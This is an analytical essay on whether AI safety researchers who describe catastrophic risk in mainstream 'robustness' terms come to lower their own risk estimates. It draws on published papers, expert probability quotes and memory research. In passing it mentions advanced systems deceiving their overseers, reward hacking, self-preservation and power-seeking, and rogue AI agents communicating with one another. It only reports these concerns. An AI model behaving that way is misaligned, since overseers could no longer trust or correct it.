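# Whether adopting mainstream vocabulary moderates researchers' private beliefs about AI risk

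## Writing about catastrophic risk as robustness, and the claim that it changes belief

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Robustness, a long-standing topic in machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from data), is a system's ability to keep working correctly on inputs that are unusual, hostile or different from its training data. A speech recogniser that learned from clean recordings and fails on noisy ones lacks robustness, and so does an image classifier that an attacker can fool by altering a picture.

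Some researchers who fear a catastrophe run experiments that their mainstream colleagues would classify as robustness research, and they describe the work to those colleagues in robustness terms. The worry about this reframing, even if it seems at first like ordinary tact, is that a researcher who spends ten years describing the risk in milder terms may come to believe it is milder.

A researcher's private estimate is the probability of catastrophe they would give if nothing depended on the answer. A public statement is anything they say or write about the risk for others. The two can differ without dishonesty, since a paper on image classifiers has no natural place for its authors' views on extinction. Researchers engage in strategic presentation when they choose milder words for an audience but their private estimate doesn't change. Self-persuasion occurs when using those words lowers the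 private estimate.

### Why a worried researcher might write about robustness

Reputation was the obvious reason to write about catastrophic risk as robustness. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a news feature on the field, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics regarded researchers who focused on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, started its early review, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, from the related question of why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. In a published conversation among the founders of Anthropic, an AI company, one of them remembered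 that in 2014 "there were just some things you couldn't say".

A reputation of that kind matters most when strangers judge a researcher's work. Conference reviewers decide which papers appear, and hiring committees read a candidate's list of papers. A reviewer can check an experiment on unfamiliar inputs but cannot check a forecast about a machine that nobody has built, so even a fair-minded reviewer will find the experiment easier to accept. The pseudonymous essayist funnyfranco (2025) makes the point bluntly in *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, claiming that researchers who want a paper in NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, propose a new technique and "keep the horror implicit". The essayist admits to being an outsider, so this is a guess about other people's motives and deserves little weight as testimony.

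Others have openly recommended careful framing. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, argued that the success of outside rules and incentives depends partly on how AI researchers react to them. He also listed ways to make researchers themselves want safe designs, including framing messages so that beneficial AI appeals to them.

The pressure has since eased. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic", and Transformer reported that applications to MATS, which trains new safety researchers, rose roughly twentyfold over three years. Students who start today have less reason to reframe their work than those who started in 2014, though people who formed their writing habits earlier may well have kept them.

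### The practice from 2016 to 2025

One Anthropic founder remembers *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) as the first mainstream paper on the subject. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and lists five research problems: avoiding side effects, avoiding "reward hacking" (a system gaming the measure of its own success), overseeing systems when human judgement is expensive, exploring safely, and robustness to distributional shift. A system that is robust in this last sense often performs well on data unlike its training data, and can detect when it is performing badly. The paper's example of a failure is a cleaning robot that learned to clean factory floors and then uses harsh chemicals in an office.

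"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains its choice of wording by noting that public discussion had dwelt on superintelligent agents. It argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them can lead to speculation without precision. The paper commits to very little about larger accidents, whose risk it calls "more difficult to gauge" than that of small ones.

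Different audiences took the paper in different ways. Olah (2016), announcing it in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine learning. The same day, Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, welcomed the paper on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project as a guide to the research it would be most excited to fund. The project was a grant-maker whose causes included potential risks from advanced AI, and four of the paper's authors were its friends and advisers. Two months later, in an interview with Baum that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, Amodei said the AI community had been "extremely positive", including Oren Etzioni, a vocal doubter of long-term AI risk. Amodei thought that many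 such doubts had come from vagueness about how anyone could work on the problem.

Amodei explained this framing as a choice about research method, unrelated to tact. He thought extreme scenarios might come eventually, and called his difference with those who worried about them "more tactical", because he wanted problems he could test, so that each experiment would correct the next. Years later, in the Anthropic conversation, a co-founder who had worked on the paper described it as "almost a kind of political project". The team had looked for problems that people would agree were reasonable and for credible names at several institutions, and the co-founder had talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support. The co-founder now thinks the paper picked the wrong problems but mattered as a "consensus-building exercise". The two accounts are compatible, and a reader in 2016 could not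 have told from the text how much each motive contributed.

Some writers openly set existential risk aside. In *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018), a blogger proposed leaving it out of the argument "for now", because present-day systems already gave enough reason for safety research.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, went further in building a vocabulary. They divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and defined robustness as resilience to adversaries, unusual situations and "Black Swan events" (rare shocks outside past experience). They motivated this work with familiar cases, including self-driving cars that misread stop signs, the 2010 stock-market crash that automated traders amplified, and the Boeing 737 MAX. They also included more alarming ideas. Under monitoring, they warned that advanced systems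 might learn to deceive the people who approve their work, and discussed this alongside Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Self-preservation and power-seeking appear under alignment, a few lines after a passage on platforms that chase clicks. Readers who already worry about loss of control will recognise these concerns, but others may see a list of engineering faults.

By 2025 safety researchers used the language of catastrophe freely enough for others to object to it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) noted that the field tended to define its goal by catastrophic risks from future systems, and argued against this. They proposed that the goal is to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause, which makes work on bias, misinformation and privacy continuous with the older safety topics. They argued about which concept would be best to have, and did not appeal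 to what sceptical reviewers would accept.

### One study, two abstracts

To illustrate the effect of wording, suppose a team trains an agent to deliver parcels in simulated towns, and the correct house in every training town has a blue door. The team then builds 200 new towns where the blue door is on the wrong house. In 140 of them, the agent drives competently to the blue door. When the team varies the door colour in a tenth of the training towns and retrains the agent, wrong deliveries fall to 24.

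One abstract for this study might run:

> AI systems far more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe if they pursue goals their developers never intended. We demonstrate a small instance of this failure. A delivery agent that performed perfectly in training went to the wrong house in 140 of 200 unfamiliar towns, though it still drove skilfully. We expect the same flaw in systems powerful enough to resist correction, and we think it is one of the more likely ways that humans could permanently lose control.

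Another might run:

> Learned agents often fail when deployment differs from training. We introduce a benchmark of 200 simulated towns in which a cue that predicted the correct address during training no longer does so. A delivery agent that performed perfectly in training chose the wrong house in 140 of these towns. Varying the cue in 10% of training towns reduced the errors to 24. Developers of delivery systems should test for such cues before deployment.

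Both versions contain the same result, 140 failures in 200. The catastrophic-risk abstract adds a forecast about systems that do not yet exist and implies that its authors take the danger seriously. Like the other version, it gives no probability, and someone can rank one route to catastrophe among the more likely ones and still think every route improbable. It also leaves out the remedy, which readers would surely want to know about.

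The robustness abstract contains no claim about catastrophe and gives no probability for it. A researcher who privately puts the probability at 40% could sign it as honestly as one who puts it at 0.01%. Readers may infer from the omission that the authors see an ordinary engineering problem, but the abstract doesn't contain that claim. Researchers who spent their careers signing statements that the danger is small might persuade themselves it was true. Since they sign no such statement here, any effect on their beliefs has to come through what they rehearse, what they leave unsaid and how their audience responds.

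In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a video-game agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In the abstract, they describe this as a failure on unfamiliar inputs and do not mention catastrophe, but in the introduction they warn that the same flaw in highly advanced systems could lead to "human disempowerment". They first called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure", then took the new name from *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022).

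In one of the cases Shah and colleagues studied, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When a new partner visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following despite mounting penalties. In their abstract, they call such behaviour "a specific form of robustness failure" and promise hypothetical cases in which it leads to catastrophic risk. They give no probability there either.

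### The claim in five premises

The claim that reframing moderates belief breaks into five parts:

1. Some researchers' private estimates are higher than their papers convey.
2. These researchers use the milder wording repeatedly.
3. Using it lowers their private estimate.
4. The lowering lasts, and adds up from one occasion to the next.
5. New evidence about AI does not explain the fall.

All five have to hold. Someone who gave each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the whole claim about a 17% chance.

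The first premise is plausible for the years when the subject was "fringe", and the co-founder's memory of things one could not say is some evidence for it. A small gap between private and public views today would be harder to interpret. It could mean that researchers never held much back, or that the third premise is true and their private estimates have already fallen to match the papers.

The second holds for only part of the field. According to Transformer, some safety researchers publish mainly on LessWrong, a forum many of their colleagues use. When Krueger looked into why such people avoid mainstream venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an outside study, describes how web forums, career advice and prize competitions sustain the community's shared ideas. If mild wording can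 lower a researcher's estimate of the risk, alarmed wording may raise the estimates of people who write mainly for that community.

The third premise is psychological, and theories of the saying-is-believing effect, self-perception and cognitive dissonance all bear on it. The fourth premise, that the shifts in belief last, is easy to overlook. If each shift fades within a week, thirty of them over a career leave a researcher roughly where he or she began.

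As for the fifth, researchers learned a great deal about AI during the years they were writing robustness papers. The Anthropic founders recall once fearing that powerful systems might not understand human values or even be able to communicate with people, and hoping that language models would help. If a researcher's estimate of the risk fell because language models turned out to understand people rather well, the change came from new evidence rather than from the vocabulary of robustness.

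### When the mainstream wording is accurate

The first objection is that many of these researchers aren't translating anything. An agent that goes to the wrong house in an unfamiliar town has failed on unfamiliar inputs, and "robustness failure" is the correct name for that. Shah and colleagues use the term as a classification in a paper that openly discusses catastrophe. Amodei told Baum that the scenarios people feared were the same concrete problems occurring in a system more powerful than humans. If he is right, a paper on reward hacking is already about catastrophic risk, and its author isn't suppressing another version of the claim. The categories are also useful for existing systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches each of three 2016 definitions to a real-world case.

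*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is a tool people can and should remain in control of, and that this takes no drastic policy. Some researchers hold this view, and when they write about reliability they are stating their whole concern. Their private estimate of catastrophic risk was already low, so the first premise fails for them.

The objection probably rules out a large share of the people one might have counted as reframers, and it is a good reason to be wary of reading concealment into a technical paper. But the claim still applies to researchers who repeatedly left the stakes out of their papers and would have written about them for a friendlier audience. The term "robustness failure" describes what went wrong but not how much it could matter, so two people can agree on the term while their private estimates of the stakes differ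 a hundredfold.

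## Other reasons why a researcher's stated risk may fall

Suppose a researcher told colleagues in 2018 that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 30%, wrote robustness papers for eight years, and now says 5%. Writing the papers is an obvious possible explanation and new evidence is another, but there are at least five more, and in most of them the researcher's own view of the danger hasn't changed.

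| Explanation | What happens | Does the private estimate fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic presentation | The researcher picks milder words for an audience | No |
| Self-persuasion | Using the milder words makes the danger seem smaller to the researcher | Yes |
| Warranted updating | New evidence gives good reason for a lower figure | Yes |
| Deference | The researcher gives weight to colleagues who think the danger is smaller | Usually |
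| Change of meaning | "Risk" or "safety" comes to cover something else | No |
| Fading attention | The researcher still holds the estimate but seldom thinks about it | No |
| Selection | Worried researchers leave the group or never join it | No, though the group's average falls |

The claim about reframing depends on researchers persuading themselves. The other six explanations can produce the same drop from 30% to 5%, or the same drop in a survey, without self-persuasion.

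### Milder words, same estimate

A researcher who is only presenting strategically would still say 30% if nothing depended on the answer. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words in the media to sound reasonable but voice fear in private, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese news report. Coxon worked alongside such people, so this is better evidence than an outsider's guess. But Coxon was also explaining a resignation and named nobody, so the remark doesn't show how common the practice is.

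In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described a stronger form of the same behaviour, "preference falsification", in which people under social pressure publicly express views they do not hold. The robustness abstract about the delivery agent is not an example, because it neither gives a figure nor denies the danger. A researcher who told a hiring committee that extinction was a fantasy, while privately putting its probability at 30%, would be falsifying in Kuran's sense. In both cases the private estimate stays the same.

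Other researchers set the question of catastrophe aside to get on with the experiment, not to manage an audience. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1989), in *Belief and Acceptance*, separated believing a proposition from accepting it. To believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one's mind is on the matter. To accept it is to adopt a policy. *Mind and Supermind*, a book on the philosophy of mind, quotes his later definition of acceptance as "including that proposition or rule among one's premisses" when deciding how to act or reason in some setting. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent, and argue the case on that basis, without feeling that it is true. In the same way, a researcher can accept "this is a reliability problem" in the laboratory and still feel that it could end very badly.

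People can choose to adopt or drop a policy of accepting a claim, but they can't choose to feel that it is true. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter applied this difference to cases where people seem to have moral or practical reasons to believe something against the evidence. Soter proposed that such reasons bear on what people should accept, not on what they should believe. If so, the prospect of a job gives a researcher a reason to write as though catastrophe were impossible, but no reason to think it unlikely.

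The third premise therefore requires a working assumption to spread beyond the papers it was meant for and change what the researcher feels to be true. This may often happen, but years of writing on that assumption don't show that it has.

### New evidence

The researcher whose estimate fell from 30% to 5% may simply have learned something. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 30% is odds of 3:7 and 5% is odds of 1:19. New evidence multiplies the odds by how likely that evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming, divided by how likely it would be if none were. Moving from 3:7 to 1:19 therefore takes evidence about eight times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is.

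Language models that understand ordinary instructions are some evidence of safety, as the Anthropic founders had hoped. But it would be hard to argue that they alone justify an eightfold drop in estimated risk, because a system can understand an instruction and still not follow it. Some of the news since 2018 has not been reassuring. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reported an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. Hinton recalled that not long ago most listeners treated the idea of rogue AI agents communicating with one another as fiction, and added, "And it's all happened." A researcher who lowered their estimate by counting only the good news would be responding to evidence, but the drop would still be unwarranted.

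Estimates can also rise in someone who writes in the mainstream vocabulary. Dan Hendrycks led *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which helped build that vocabulary. In 2023 he gave a probability of doom above 80% and said that two years earlier it had been about 20%. The quotation appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence would kill everyone. One researcher's case is weak evidence, and by 2023 Hendrycks was also running a charity devoted to catastrophic risk, where alarmed colleagues might have pushed the figure up. Still, something other than the robustness vocabulary had a much larger effect on his estimate.

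Talking yourself into a lower risk estimate can feel the same as lowering it because of good evidence. A researcher who has done the former can usually list evidence for the lower figure, and probably believes it. The difference is whether the estimate would have fallen as far if the same researcher had seen the same evidence over the same eight years but written for readers who took extinction seriously. If it would still have been 5%, the vocabulary did not contribute to the drop.

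### Other people's opinions

A researcher's stated risk may also fall through deference, which means moving an estimate towards those of people whose judgement one respects. This can be reasonable. If a dozen competent colleagues have seen the same experiments and think the danger is small, the disagreement gives the researcher a reason to suspect a mistake in their own thinking, even if they cannot find it.

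Hinton was unusually open about adjusting his estimate for other people's views when he answered questions in June 2024 at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He said a plausible figure that took into account the opinions of everybody he knew was "sort of 10 to 20%."

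If Hinton would bet at 10 to 20%, that is his private estimate, and the higher figure is only one input to it. But his phrase "I don't say that" could also mean that he believes the higher figure and withholds it because it would sound extreme. Deference to other people's views fits his stated reason better, since he cited what others think and said nothing about how an audience would react.

Hinton's other statements don't settle whether his estimate is a considered average of his friends' opinions. When an interviewer asked him for a number in March 2023, he laughed and put it between 0 and 100%, according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*. In 2025, TechSpot quoted him giving 10 to 20% and calling it "just a wild guess". That June he told the interviewer Steven Bartlett that he often says 10 to 20% but "that's just gut", according to a transcript on The Singju Post. In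 the same interview he placed himself between Yann LeCun, a former colleague who expects humans to stay in control, and Yudkowsky, who is sure they won't, and said he didn't know where in between the truth lay. A wild guess differs from a considered average, although a rough average might well feel like a guess to the person making it.

In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate, that nobody really knew how to make one, and that 1% would be silly, as 凤凰网 reported. He also said that the likely time until such a disaster had fallen from his earlier view of 30 to 50 years to perhaps ten years or less. His risk estimate had hardly changed even though his timeline had become much shorter, which is roughly what one would expect if the estimate mostly followed other people's opinions or had become a stock answer.

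Hinton gave both figures in a single answer, but *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes only his "more than 50 percent", while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives only his 10 to 20%. Someone who read the first and then the second could easily conclude that he had become much less worried.

### The same word for a different danger

A researcher's stated risk may fall because they start using the word "risk" differently, even if their belief stays the same. "Risk" can mean a bad event, the probability of that event, or a combination of its probability and severity. A 2% chance of human extinction is a small risk if the word means probability, but an enormous one if it also takes severity into account. A researcher who used to say "the risk is serious", thinking of how bad extinction would be, and now says "the risk is small", thinking of how likely it is, may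 have had the same 2% in mind throughout.

Soares made a related complaint in 2025, while arguing for blunt speech in a dispute over a California bill on advanced AI. A commenter had suggested a sentence that the bill's supporters would happily say, about the lack of constraints that might help mitigate extreme risks. Soares objected that "risks" is the word for unlikely, extreme outcomes. He said that someone who thinks a car is hurtling towards a cliff edge doesn't propose a talk about gravity risks. He added that the phrasing lets a speaker "pretend the risks are tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday".

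Published wording can be a poor measure of private belief. If a researcher's papers use the phrase "mitigating extreme risks" every year from 2018 to 2026, the researcher's private estimate of the risk could have fallen from 30% to 5%, or risen from 5% to 30%, without any change in the wording.

A researcher's stated risk may also fall because the question has changed. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* lists two estimates that Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, gave in 2023. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period at 46%. If an interviewer had asked him the second question one year and the first the next, his stated risk would have more than halved without any change in his beliefs.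 Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from people using AI as a weapon to systems slipping out of human control. In the same article, Hinton's 10 to 20% is for human extinction, while the 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is for things going "really, really badly", so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The meaning of "safety" has also broadened. Under the definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer, it covers bias, misinformation and privacy as well as loss of control. A researcher who used the word in 2018 to mean keeping control of superhuman systems might be thinking about biased hiring tools when they say in 2026 that "AI safety is going fairly well".

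### A belief that seldom comes to mind

Fading attention changes neither the researcher's belief nor their vocabulary. The researcher would still say 30% after thinking about it for an hour, but never spends that hour because there are reviews to answer and a benchmark to fix. Cohen's account of belief allows for this. The disposition to feel that something is true shows itself only when one's mind is on the matter, so a person can go months without thinking about extinction and still believe in the danger as firmly as ever.

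A researcher's stated risk may fall because their current work influences their first answer. When asked what worries them about AI, researchers tend to mention whatever they worked on that week. When asked for a number at short notice, they may give one that fits their current project, then revise it upwards if the conversation goes on. A quick survey would then record a fall that a long interview would not.

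*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* describes a different way that concern can fade, among people who talk about catastrophe constantly. Its authors have the impression that many in Silicon Valley trade probabilities of catastrophe "a bit like baseball cards" and soon lose sight of what even 5% would mean for everyone alive. These people keep quoting the number but stop being alarmed by it. This is only an impression, and it comes from people who want more alarm. If the impression is right, though, frequent talk about the danger can dull alarm as much as silence can, and the mildness of the vocabulary isn't what matters.

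### When the worried leave

The explanations so far concern individual researchers. A group's average risk estimate can also fall through selection, as people join or leave, even if no one's own estimate changes.

A field's average estimate of risk can fall without anyone changing their mind if worried researchers leave. For example, if 40 of 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the other 60 put it at 5%, the mean is (40 × 30 + 60 × 5) / 100, or 15%. If 20 of the worried researchers then leave for jobs elsewhere, the mean among the remaining 80 is (20 × 30 + 60 × 5) / 80, or 11.25%, which is a quarter lower.

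The mean could also reach 11.25% in two other ways. If everybody stays and 60 newcomers join, each of whom says 5%, the mean is 1,800 / 160, or 11.25%. The mean is also 11.25% if nobody comes or goes and the forty worried researchers persuade themselves to lower their estimates from 30% to about 20.6%. The claim about reframing needs this last case, but readers could not tell it from the other two if a survey published only its averages. The median wouldn't help, because it is 5% before and after in all three cases. Following the same people from one survey to the next would distinguish them.

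Some researchers leave over safety concerns. Coxon resigned on safety grounds, and Koopman (2026), in *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, reported the accusation that Anthropic was "gambling with our lives". Hinton left Google in 2023 after becoming deeply concerned about AI, according to Fortune. Two departures don't establish a trend, but if worried researchers leave, the average risk estimate inside a company could fall. People who leave also tend to be heard more afterwards, so higher estimates from former employees could appear in the press at the same time.

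Some researchers never enter the group that a survey counts. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who attended two academic conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Safety researchers who publish mainly on LessWrong and see no reason to attend such conferences would be scarce in such a sample, however worried they were. Selection can also push the average up. If 20 people who say 30% join a hundred whose mean is 15%, the mean rises to 17.5%. The surge of applicants to safety training programmes may have had a similar effect on the groups they joined.

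### Two cases with two explanations at once

Suppose a researcher has written about robustness for eight years, has watched AI systems improve, and now sincerely puts the risk at 10%, down from 30%. Suppose also that a careful reading of the evidence would have lowered the estimate only to 20%. The justified drop, from 30% to 20%, takes the odds from 3:7 to 1:4, dividing them by about 1.7. The unjustified drop, from 20% to 10%, takes them from 1:4 to 1:9, dividing them by 2.25. Warranted updating and self-persuasion therefore both lowered the estimate, and self-persuasion had a slightly larger effect.

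Habit may also affect how a researcher interprets evidence. After years of treating each failure as a fault to repair, the researcher sees each new failure as one more repairable fault, while a colleague who writes for an alarmed forum sees the same failure as a warning. Both can cite the same experiment. Nobody can directly observe how much of the fall in the researcher's stated risk the evidence justified. Estimating it would require a neutral view of what the experiment is worth, which is much of what the two disagree about.

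The second case involves ten researchers who all privately think the chance is 30%. Nine of them say 5% in public because they want to be taken seriously. The tenth is new, respects the others, and gives all ten opinions equal weight. The average of one estimate of 30% and nine of 5% is 7.5%, so the newcomer now sincerely believes 7.5%, and for a respectable reason.

Nine of these researchers are presenting strategically, and one, the newcomer, is deferring to them. Kuran expected that when enough people hide what they think, those who learn from them come to sincerely hold the public view. Here the mild vocabulary lowered the newcomer's private estimate, which is partly consistent with the claim about reframing, but the nine who used the vocabulary did not change their own estimates. The newcomer's estimate should return immediately to 30% on learning what the others really thought.

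## The saying-is-believing effect

The saying-is-believing effect is the laboratory finding that looks most like the third premise, that using milder wording lowers a researcher's private estimate. People often adapt a description to what the listener already thinks of the subject, which psychologists call audience tuning. Their own memory or judgement of the subject then tends to move towards the description they gave. In an example from Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021), people describe a new colleague more warmly to someone who likes her, and later remember her behaviour more favourably.

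### Describing a stranger

E. Tory Higgins and W. S. Rholes first showed the effect in 1978, and most later experiments copy their procedure. A student reads a short essay about another student, whose behaviour a reader could judge favourably or unfavourably. In a version that researchers in Germany later used, Michael has climbed Mount McKinley and piloted a jet-powered boat without knowing much about boats, which could seem adventurous or reckless. He also uses coupons, buys things on sale and avoids lending money to friends, so a reader could see him as thrifty or stingy.

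The experimenter asks the student to describe Michael, without naming him, to a volunteer who knows him and will try to pick him out of a group. In passing, the experimenter mentions that the volunteer likes Michael, or that he doesn't. The volunteer is usually fictional. Students who think the volunteer likes Michael write kinder descriptions than students who think he doesn't, although their only task is to make Michael recognisable. Later the experimenter asks them to reproduce the original essay as exactly as they can, and their versions are biased in the same direction as their descriptions. In the 1978 study this happened even with students who first tried to recall the essay two weeks later.

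Higgins and Rholes also included students who learned the listener's opinion, read the essay and expected to write a message, but never wrote it. Their recall was not biased in either direction. This result favours the claim about reframing, because recall changed only when students put the tuned description into their own words.

They first proposed that writing the message leaves a second, slanted record in memory beside the record of the essay, and that the record of the essay fades faster. If that fully explained the effect, anyone who kept writing mild descriptions would drift towards believing them, whatever they thought of their readers.

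### When the listener doesn't understand

*Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) tested this by varying what students were told after they gave their message. In the first experiment, 65 students at the University of Cologne described Michael to a listener called Armin, who supposedly had to identify him among 30 other people. Ten minutes later, the experimenter told half of them that Armin had identified Michael and the other half that he had not. Then everyone tried to recall the essay. Two coders, who didn't know which group a student belonged to, rated each message and each recalled essay from -5 (extremely negative) to 5 (extremely positive).

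The students tuned their messages as usual. The messages averaged 1.00 when Armin liked Michael and -0.86 when he disliked him. Recall followed the same pattern among students who heard that Armin had succeeded, averaging 0.84 and -0.63. Among those who heard that he had failed, the averages were 0.16 and 0.00, which did not differ reliably.

When the listener succeeded, the two groups' recall differed by d = 1.23, or about one and a quarter standard deviations, which is large for social psychology. On the rating scale, however, that is less than a point and a half out of ten, and it compares students whom the experimenter pushed in opposite directions. Each push moved recall by about two-thirds of a point relative to students whose listener failed. This smaller figure is the better guide for a researcher who writes for one sceptical field, because that researcher, like each student, is pushed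 in only one direction.

The students heard the news about Armin after they had finished writing, so it couldn't have changed what they wrote or how often they had gone over the favourable parts. The slanted message was in their memory either way, but they relied on it only when it seemed to have worked.

### Why trust in the listener matters

In the second experiment, the researchers did not tell the students the outcome, and they varied Armin's identity. For half of the 66 students he was a fellow student, and for the rest he was a trainee at a nearby hairdressing school, a group that Cologne students had rated as unlike themselves. Students tuned their messages to both, but only those writing to the fellow student showed a reliable bias in recall. Before the recall test, the students rated how far one could trust Armin's judgement of other people on a scale from 1 to 7. The fellow student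 scored about 4.5 and the trainee about 3.9.

The third experiment combined both changes with 127 students. The table gives the average recall score in every condition of the three experiments.

| Experiment | Listener | Outcome | Listener likes Michael | Listener dislikes Michael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unspecified | Identified him | 0.84 | -0.63 | 1.47 |
| 1 | Unspecified | Failed | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
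| 2 | Fellow student | Not told | 0.91 | -0.82 | 1.73 |
| 2 | Hairdressing trainee | Not told | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 3 | Fellow student | Identified him | 1.22 | -0.72 | 1.94 |
| 3 | Fellow student | Failed | -0.13 | -0.24 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Hairdressing trainee | Identified him | 0.28 | -0.57 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Hairdressing trainee | Failed | -0.13 | -0.16 | 0.03 |

Whether the message succeeded mattered more than whether it went to a fellow student or a trainee. When it failed, the lean in recall disappeared for both groups. When a message to a trainee succeeded, about half of the usual lean appeared, though this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Success also raised trust in both groups, to about 4.6, compared with 3.5 after failure. The tone of the message correlated with the tone of recall at 0.44 among students with above-average trust, compared with 0.01 among the less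 trusting.

Echterhoff and colleagues explain this by shared reality, a speaker's sense that the audience sees a subject the same way, which makes the common view feel true. People look for it most when the facts are unclear. Echterhoff and colleagues cite a study in which Muzafer Sherif had groups watch a fixed point of light in a dark room, where it seems to move. Each group soon agreed on how far the light moved, though the distance differed between groups, and members kept to their group's figure when they later judged alone. Michael's character is similarly ambiguous. A student who has described him as adventurous to someone who knows him and understood the description has some reason to think he really is adventurous.

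Some people who argue against their own opinion later change it, and psychologists often attribute this to discomfort at the inconsistency. That explanation fits the saying-is-believing effect badly. If it were right, students who slanted a description and then learned that it had failed should have felt more discomfort and leaned further toward their own slant, but they leaned less.

### Tuning without believing

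If trust is what matters, people who adapt their message to a listener for some other reason should not find their own recall shifting to match it. *Shared Reality* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine, 2009) describes 2008 experiments in which Echterhoff, Higgins and two colleagues gave students such reasons. Some students could earn money by matching the listener's view, and others had to amuse him with a caricature of the target. Both groups slanted their messages more than students in the usual procedure did, but their recall was not slanted. In a further experiment, the experimenter explicitly told students to fit the description to the listener's attitude, and again their recall showed no slant. German students writing to a Turkish listener reported making a special effort to adapt, and they too remembered the essay without the slant.

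Students who tuned their messages for money or amusement were no better than the others at telling whether short statements came from the essay or from their own message. The researchers tested this because people who know they are exaggerating might keep better track of which words are their own, which would be the obvious explanation for the result. These students did trust the listener, and their own message, less.

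Across these experiments, students also rated how far outside demands had shaped their message, and those ratings had almost no correlation with the size of the lean. Students who felt pressured could still drift, provided they thought the listener was probably right. Similarly, researchers who say they write about robustness only because reviewers expect it may still come to believe what they write.

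An experiment by Alexander Todorov (2002) had a somewhat different result. He also explicitly told some participants to suit the audience, and this removed the lean from their impressions of the target person but not from their memory of what they had read. Echterhoff and colleagues report the result that way in the introduction to their 2005 paper, although later in the paper they write, more loosely, that the effects disappeared. Their own blunt instruction in 2008 removed the lean from memory as well. Because the two sets of results disagree about memory, we can't be confident that strategic presentation leaves it unaffected.

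Slanted memories may still affect a researcher's estimate of catastrophic risk, even though the estimate is a judgement and Todorov's result about impressions is reassuring. People who know they slanted a message can discount it when they form an opinion, but they may find it harder to discount a slanted memory, because it looks like plain fact. A researcher who has described a string of experiments as "reliability issues" might correct for the wording when a friend asks for a probability, but still remember the experiments as less worrying than they were.

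### Which audiences people take seriously

Machine-learning reviewers differ from hairdressing trainees, so it matters which qualities in a listener produce the effect. High status alone doesn't seem to produce it. In one experiment that Echterhoff and colleagues review, students described an employee either to a temporary worker of their own rank or to a member of the company's board. They adjusted their descriptions to suit both listeners, but their memories shifted only toward the temporary worker's view, although the board member presumably knew more about judging employees. The students trusted the temporary worker more and felt closer to him.

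Knausenberger, Wagner and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic authority in communication effects on memory*, found in two experiments that participants' memory shifted towards a listener's view only when the listener was an expert on the topic. In the first, participants described a person to a layman or to a personnel psychologist. In the second, the topic was the usefulness of biofuel, the closest this research comes to a dispute about a technology, and one of the listeners was a high-status expert in another field. The board-member result is hard to reconcile with this finding. The reason may be that a company director seems more like a boss than an expert, and so not someone people would go to to find out what is true.

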